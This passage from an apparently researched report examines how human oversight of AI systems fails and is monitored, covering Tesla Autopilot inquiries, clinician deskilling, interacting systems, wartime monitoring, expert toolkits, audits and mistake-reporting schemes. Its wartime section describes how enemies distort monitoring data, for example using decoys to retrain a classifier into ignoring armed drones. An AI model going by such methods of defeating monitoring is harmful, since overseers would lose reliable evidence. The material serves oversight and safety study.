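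Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
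- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

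These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention, which then relied mainly on detecting slight force on the steering wheel. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, so the indicator could appear normal while nobody was supervising the car. The design also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when a driver persisted. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically. In 43 of the 55 inadvertent switch-offs that investigators studied in detail, the crash followed within five seconds.

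The inquiry is good evidence of how supervision failed but, like other accident investigations, not of how often it failed. Tesla's data had large gaps because the company mostly received reports of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. A car also needed a mobile connection and an intact antenna to send its report, so even some severe crashes were missing.

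In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars and sent them new software. The software made warnings more prominent and would suspend drivers from using the automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

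On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the original inquiry and opened another into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars with the new software. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. When investigators covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Michigan Public reported that investigators also asked Tesla how it had used research on human behaviour to test the fix.

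The 20 crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because it might have reduced crashes without ending them. To measure its effect, researchers would need the distance driven with Autopilot before and after the update, along with a complete count of crashes. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures installation and does not show whether drivers pay more attention.

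NHTSA appears not to have published a result from the second inquiry, more than two years after opening it. In July 2026, the agency closed a different Tesla investigation, into unexpected braking (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

### Operators' skill without the machine

People who work with AI every day may get worse at doing the same work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study took place at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

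The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived with 648 in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or seasons could explain some of the fall. The researchers adjusted for several such factors and still found a decline.

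A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the gap between their first and last figures.

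The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without the software during a period when they often used it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using AI. Their trial also does not rule out a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

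The Polish situation is closer to the one at the base, where operators use the classifier every night and must suddenly work without it if it fails. An instructor could check their skill each month by removing the labels from some recorded objects and comparing the operators' answers with those from before the classifier was introduced. A single operator's result is unreliable. Three of the six experienced doctors in Norway improved and three declined, and one went from 14.3 to 27.7 per cent with only 47 examinations in the last phase. An instructor should look for a trend across the crew before changing the training, and for repeated poor results before taking one operator off duty.

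### Unexpected behaviour between systems

Connected systems can behave badly together even if each works as designed. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.27059 times the first. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until the book cost more than 23 million dollars. A test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong.

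Suppose a neighbouring base buys the same system, and both fire without approval at night. An interceptor is small, fast and often flies towards the other base, so each classifier flags 80 per cent of the other's interceptors as hostile drones. If one base shoots at a goose, the other responds to that launch with an average of 0.8 launches, the first responds to those with 0.64, and so on. The expected total is:

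1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 launches

If each system fires two interceptors per target, each launch leads to an average of 1.6 more, and the exchange grows until the launchers are empty. The six-shot cap in the night orders would stop the exchange even if nobody had foreseen its cause. Transponders on the interceptors would be a more lasting solution.

The pattern would not be visible in either base's log alone, because each would contain only apparent attacks and correct responses. Someone has to compare both logs on a common clock and look for launches that follow each other. This is difficult in large systems. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring, and cite work showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all the agents in a distributed system at the same instant. Engineers can find some of these interactions by connecting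 the systems in simulation before connecting the real ones, and should repeat this when either system is updated.

### Monitoring in war

War interferes with most steps of the monitoring loop. Often no one can establish what a weapon hit, and the cases in which someone can may not be typical. Suppose the base fires at everything the classifier flags after the ceasefire and hits it all. It later finds the wreckage of 90 per cent of the hostile drones but only 30 per cent of the harmless objects, because birds and small camera drones leave little behind. Of the objects it can identify, 59 per cent would be hostile, compared with 32 per cent of all alarms, so the commander would trust the classifier far too much.

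Peacetime monitoring has a milder version of this problem. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that correct labels are often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in service. If a base's crew identifies only half of the objects it shoots at, the monthly figures should list the other half as unknown, and an officer should calculate how bad the result would be if most of them were harmless.

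Secrecy can keep evidence from the people who need it. Intelligence staff may know that an object was friendly but be unable to tell the supplier. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how to monitor a system on a network with no outside connection. An officer at the base might carry the logs to the supplier's cleared engineers once a week, which would delay every correction by up to seven days.

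An enemy can deliberately distort the data used to monitor a system. Areej warns that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can affect both what a system observes and how it adapts. Russia has sent cheap decoys into Ukraine alongside its attack drones. If the classifier flags decoys, the crew may learn to distrust its alarms just before a real attack. If a model that keeps learning treats decoys as harmless, it may start to ignore armed drones that look similar. An enemy may also hold back a new drone until the main assault, so that monitoring shows no fall in detection until the assault begins. Test flights with unfamiliar designs guard against this better than reviewing past alarms does.

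When a drone loses its data link, the people monitoring it can lose all evidence of what it did. Homeland Security News Wire describes a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had used ten drones that identified and attacked targets by themselves once cut off from their link. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. The wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself. Both accounts come from parties to the war. If such a drone destroys itself on impact, its log is lost too, and its makers may never learn of a mistake unless someone else films the strike. A force that examines only the drones that return will judge their performance from an unrepresentative sample.

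One response is to let permission lapse when there is no recent evidence to support it. The base's orders could allow the system to fire without approval only if the last test flights took place within the past 30 days and the link to the guards is working. This prevents the base from relying on an old test result indefinitely, but an enemy who learned of the rule could jam the link to force the restriction. The crew would then have to approve every shot during an attack, so the commander would need enough operators on duty who had kept up their practice.

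## Interviews, surveys and audits: whether organisations do what they plan

A rule that permission lapses without recent test flights helps only if someone flies them every month and headquarters keeps paying for them. To find out whether organisations do this, researchers can ask people who work on military AI, and auditors can compare records with plans. People can describe unwritten habits, but they may describe what should happen instead of what does. Auditors check conduct more directly, but they depend largely on written records.

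### What 49 experts proposed

AutoPractices, a project at the University of Southern Denmark, asked 49 people how to keep humans in charge throughout the life of a military AI system. The project ran from June 2024 to December 2025 with European Research Council funding and worked with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Its main result is a toolkit of 54 practices, the Center for War Studies' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The project prefers the term "human agency", which it defines as the capacity to foresee what a system will do, decide on an action in time, and act in a way that can affect the system's use. This definition is close to NATO's description of control.

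The team chose participants for their expertise in AI, particularly in defence. They were political and ethical, technical, legal, military and civil-society experts from every continent except Antarctica, and all took part in a personal capacity. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, explains that the team did not publish the number of participants in each group because participants might have categorised themselves differently. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 49 had served in an armed force.

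Participants could answer an online survey, give an interview or attend a workshop. The survey had eight open questions, all optional, and most asked for up to three concerns or activities. Interviewers adapted their questions to each person's field. The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes and discussed them with 21 participants at two workshops in May and June 2025. The same 21 people later commented on a draft of the toolkit, which arranges the practices by the nine stages of a lifecycle model from the IEEE:

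| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 11 | Decide where AI is unsuitable and how long a system may run before someone retests it |
| Research and development | 7 | Record gaps in the training data and make sure people read the record |
| Procurement | 3 | Check that the supplier's priorities have not displaced the buyer's objectives |
| Testing | 8 | Commission independent audits as well as reading the supplier's results |
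| Education and training | 7 | Practise checking the system's output against other information |
| Political and strategic considerations | 3 | Consider whether AI makes it easier to resort to force |
| Command and tactical use (two stages) | 6 | Slow the tempo, or have several operators review a targeting decision |
| Review, reuse or retirement | 4 | Have a mixed panel of experts decide whether to keep, pause or update the system |
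| All stages | 5 | Add safeguards for systems that keep learning in service |

The stage before development has almost twice as many practices as the two stages of use combined. Most of the participants' answers also concerned early stages, although some participants thought the project's definition of agency focused on the moment of use. According to the toolkit, commanders may believe they have more agency than they do, because people they never met have already narrowed their choices.

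The numbers show where participants had suggestions, which may not be where control most often fails. The toolkit does not report how many people supported each practice, and the project did not test any of the practices in an armed force.

### Which findings carry more weight

The survey included direct questions about training, testing, accountability and risk assessment, so it is unsurprising that all four became themes. Feedback between users and developers also became one of the final eight themes, although no survey question mentioned it and it was not among the nine themes the team had expected from its reading. Its emergence is therefore better evidence of a concern participants shared than that of the other four, although interviewers may sometimes have raised the subject.

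On feedback, one participant wanted contracts that let users ask for changes at no extra cost if a system's drift reduces human control. Another wanted a culture in which people report mistakes "without restraint". The toolkit adds that someone should review feedback before developers use it in an update, and that lessons from one setting may not apply in another. It also acknowledges that many forces buy finished products, whose future users had no chance to influence the design.

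Participants wanted training for ministers, developers and testers as well as operators, with regular updates and practice on ambiguous cases and outright failures. These were proposals, and the experiments on automation bias are better evidence of whether such training changes decisions.

Several participants agreed to be named, including Jessica Dorsey, Zena Assaad and Jack Shanahan. Dorsey and Assaad co-wrote the comparison of lifecycle models that calls for involving operators in planning and developers in incident analysis, and Shanahan has argued for testing within military units. The toolkit's agreement with their published views therefore does not independently confirm those views. People who accept an invitation to help strengthen human agency probably value it already. An officer who considers human approval a dangerous delay might have given different answers, but had less reason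 to take part.

### Choices the toolkit leaves open

The workshops used a scenario about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles, which the toolkit reproduces in an appendix. Participants had to choose between options such as these:

- The swarm selects the data it sends to its operators, or sends everything and causes delays.
- Developers document and sign off every important decision, which slows the project, or team leaders decide how much to record.
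- An operator can teach the swarm during a mission that an object is harmless, or must log the object and wait for testers to approve the change.

Each option helps control in one way and weakens it in another. If an operator at the fictional base could teach the classifier that the rescue team's drone is harmless, the team would be safer that night. But the system might then also ignore an enemy drone of the same make, and nobody would have tested the change. The toolkit does not report which options participants preferred, so readers cannot tell from it how far lawyers, engineers and officers disagreed.

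The toolkit also leaves cybersecurity measures for later work, does not cover how poorer forces could acquire the necessary staff and equipment, and assumes that the people involved act in good faith. It does not rank its 54 practices for a force that has the resources for only ten. Instead, it advises the force to take stock of its resources, compare its current practices with the list and choose its own priorities.

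### Audits of how governments buy AI

American auditors have found gaps in some of the same areas. In June 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and had no timeline for doing so. The armed services had no AI-specific guidance either. That December, GAO found that the department had not formally defined its AI workforce and so could not fully identify who belonged to it. Without that information, it is difficult to plan training or replace people who leave.

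GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Department of Defense. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. In some cases, companies had offered AI to an agency that had set no specific requirements for it. The AutoPractices participants recommend setting limits early, but this is hard in such cases because the product exists before anyone has decided what it should be allowed to do.

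*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, beSpacific's repost of a GAO summary, reports that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it. A buyer who discovers that a contract gives the government too few rights to the data may therefore never warn the next buyer. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies. Officials also had trouble getting data scientists to help assess companies' proposals.

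GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common a problem is across the government. The Pentagon alone had a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The finding about lessons learned is better supported than the sample suggests, because it is based partly on agency-wide policies.

In Britain, the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in January 2025 that the Ministry of Defence's practice on AI lagged behind its rhetoric. The committee took evidence from witnesses but did not audit contracts. It was also more worried about slow adoption than weak control, so its report is only loosely comparable to GAO's work.

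### A programme that came apart

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme predates most of the current debate about AI in targeting, but it affects human control because it helps American forces learn when they have hit the wrong people. They cannot correct the database, software or order behind a strike unless someone establishes what the strike hit.

The department published an action plan for the programme in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, published a review of what had become of it:

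| Part of the programme | By February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee of senior officials | Had met seven times | Stopped meeting |
| Data platform | On track for first use in October 2025 | Lost its funding |
| Dedicated staff | In post, though 15 organisations had trouble hiring | Many left or moved to other work |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires | Established | Lost staff and leaders |

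By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had fully met none by the deadline. This result may overstate how far behind the department was, because many actions counted as complete only once every assigned command or service had finished. If ten organisations each independently have a 90 per cent chance of completing an action on time, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35 per cent. The losses after February 2025 are more serious evidence, because they undid finished work.

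Some of the problems had started earlier. The steering committee did not name the offices mainly responsible for completing actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan appeared, and it did not track progress adequately. Some actions also had to wait for others that were late.

A safeguard can disappear without anyone openly deciding to abolish it. In February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. An official at one command told the reviewers that the command had largely given up its staff and functions for this work by March 2025. Another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

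The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law, according to The Intercept (2026).

The effect on feedback was already visible in the war with Iran. On the day the review came out, the top American commander in the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the data platform could have done this. It also quotes a former chief of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence, who called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

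Just Security also notes that the previous inspector general had been dismissed and that his successor's past links to the Trump administration have led some to question the office's independence. But many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. Both criticisms suggest the review is more likely to understate the losses than exaggerate them.

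The review did not examine AI, and the available records may not allow anyone to do so. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. Military Times reports that, at a later congressional hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed adding this information to the reports. At the same hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that some AI systems may be hard to audit after the fact. Under the present rules, an auditor could find no AI-related errors in the annual reports even if there had been many.

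### Where links between stages break

At the base, a report of a mistake has to go through several people before it can lead to a change in the classifier. Suppose operators notice 40 near misses in a year and report half of them. The duty officer forwards half of those reports to headquarters, which forwards half of what it receives to the supplier. The supplier then hears about five of the 40. Everyone in the chain may think the arrangement works, because each of them passes on some reports.

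Separate budgets are one reason links break, because one office can save money by creating costs for another. Suppose the purchasing office saves 2 million euros by choosing a radar with a shorter range, and the base then needs a second operator on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people. If each costs 80,000 euros a year, the base spends an extra 400,000 euros a year, which cancels the saving after five years, even though the purchasing office met its target. If the base cannot find the money, it will probably run the system with one operator.

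Contractors may also hold the data that would show what went wrong. GAO found that some agencies buy AI as a service, where the supplier provides the capability and its outputs on an ongoing basis. A base with such a contract might receive labels on a screen but have no right to the stored camera images. Its officers could then count the wrong labels but not find out what they had in common.

Staff rotation removes knowledge that nobody wrote down. If a third of the crew moves on each year, only about 30 per cent of those who took part in the acceptance trial will still be there after three years. Their replacements may know that the orders forbid firing in fog, but they won't have seen the trial that led to the rule. Secrecy has a similar effect when someone who knows about a fault is not allowed to describe it to the person who could correct it.

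Schedule pressure can reduce a safety check to paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that a safety study completed shortly before the accident should have revealed the danger. The manufacturer, the ministry's project team and an independent adviser all took part in the study, but they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long record. The project team was also coping with cuts and reorganisation. AI played no part in the accident, but a project team could treat the risk assessment of an AI model the same way if the model had already worked for years.

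### Reporting mistakes

Many near misses go unnoticed unless the person involved describes them. An operator might approve a shot without looking, notice just in time that the target is a rescue drone, cancel the shot and tell nobody. The log would show an approval and a cancellation, which could equally mean that the operator was being careful.

Fear of punishment can discourage people from reporting mistakes, which makes a bad unit look safer than it is. In the 1990s, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but found that they had higher recorded error rates. Interviews and observation suggested that their members were more willing to discuss mistakes. The study covered too few units to settle how leadership affects error, but it does show that a low number of reports is poor evidence of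 safety.

Civil aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts may contact the writer with questions before they remove identifying details and add the report to a database. They also send alerts about hazards to people who can act on them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional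 violation if the person reported it within ten days. This waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

Denmark provides clearer evidence that such protection changes behaviour. A 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. Their organisation received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Mistakes are very unlikely to have increased 65-fold in a year, so controllers must previously have left most of them unreported.

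The increase does not prove that the scheme prevented accidents. Flying has become safer over the decades for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and serious accidents are too rare in a small country to show the effect of one law. Voluntary reports also cannot establish how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people did not report. They are useful mainly for finding hazards that nobody had thought to measure.

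The AutoPractices proposals include a counterpart to the aircraft "black box" that would record malfunctions and events during use. Such a recorder could show that an operator at the base approved the system's proposal after two seconds. Only the operator could explain that the picture had failed to load, or that a superior had just complained about slow decisions.

A military scheme would need some changes from the civilian one. The office that receives the reports would need security clearance and should sit outside the operator's chain of command. The scheme could protect an operator who admits to approving six proposals unread, but not one who knowingly fired at a rescue team. The office would also need authority to describe the fault to the supplier without naming the crew.

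An auditor could then compare the reports with the system's log. If the log shows 30 approvals in under two seconds and the crew has reported no difficulties all year, the auditor should interview the operators before concluding that there are no problems.
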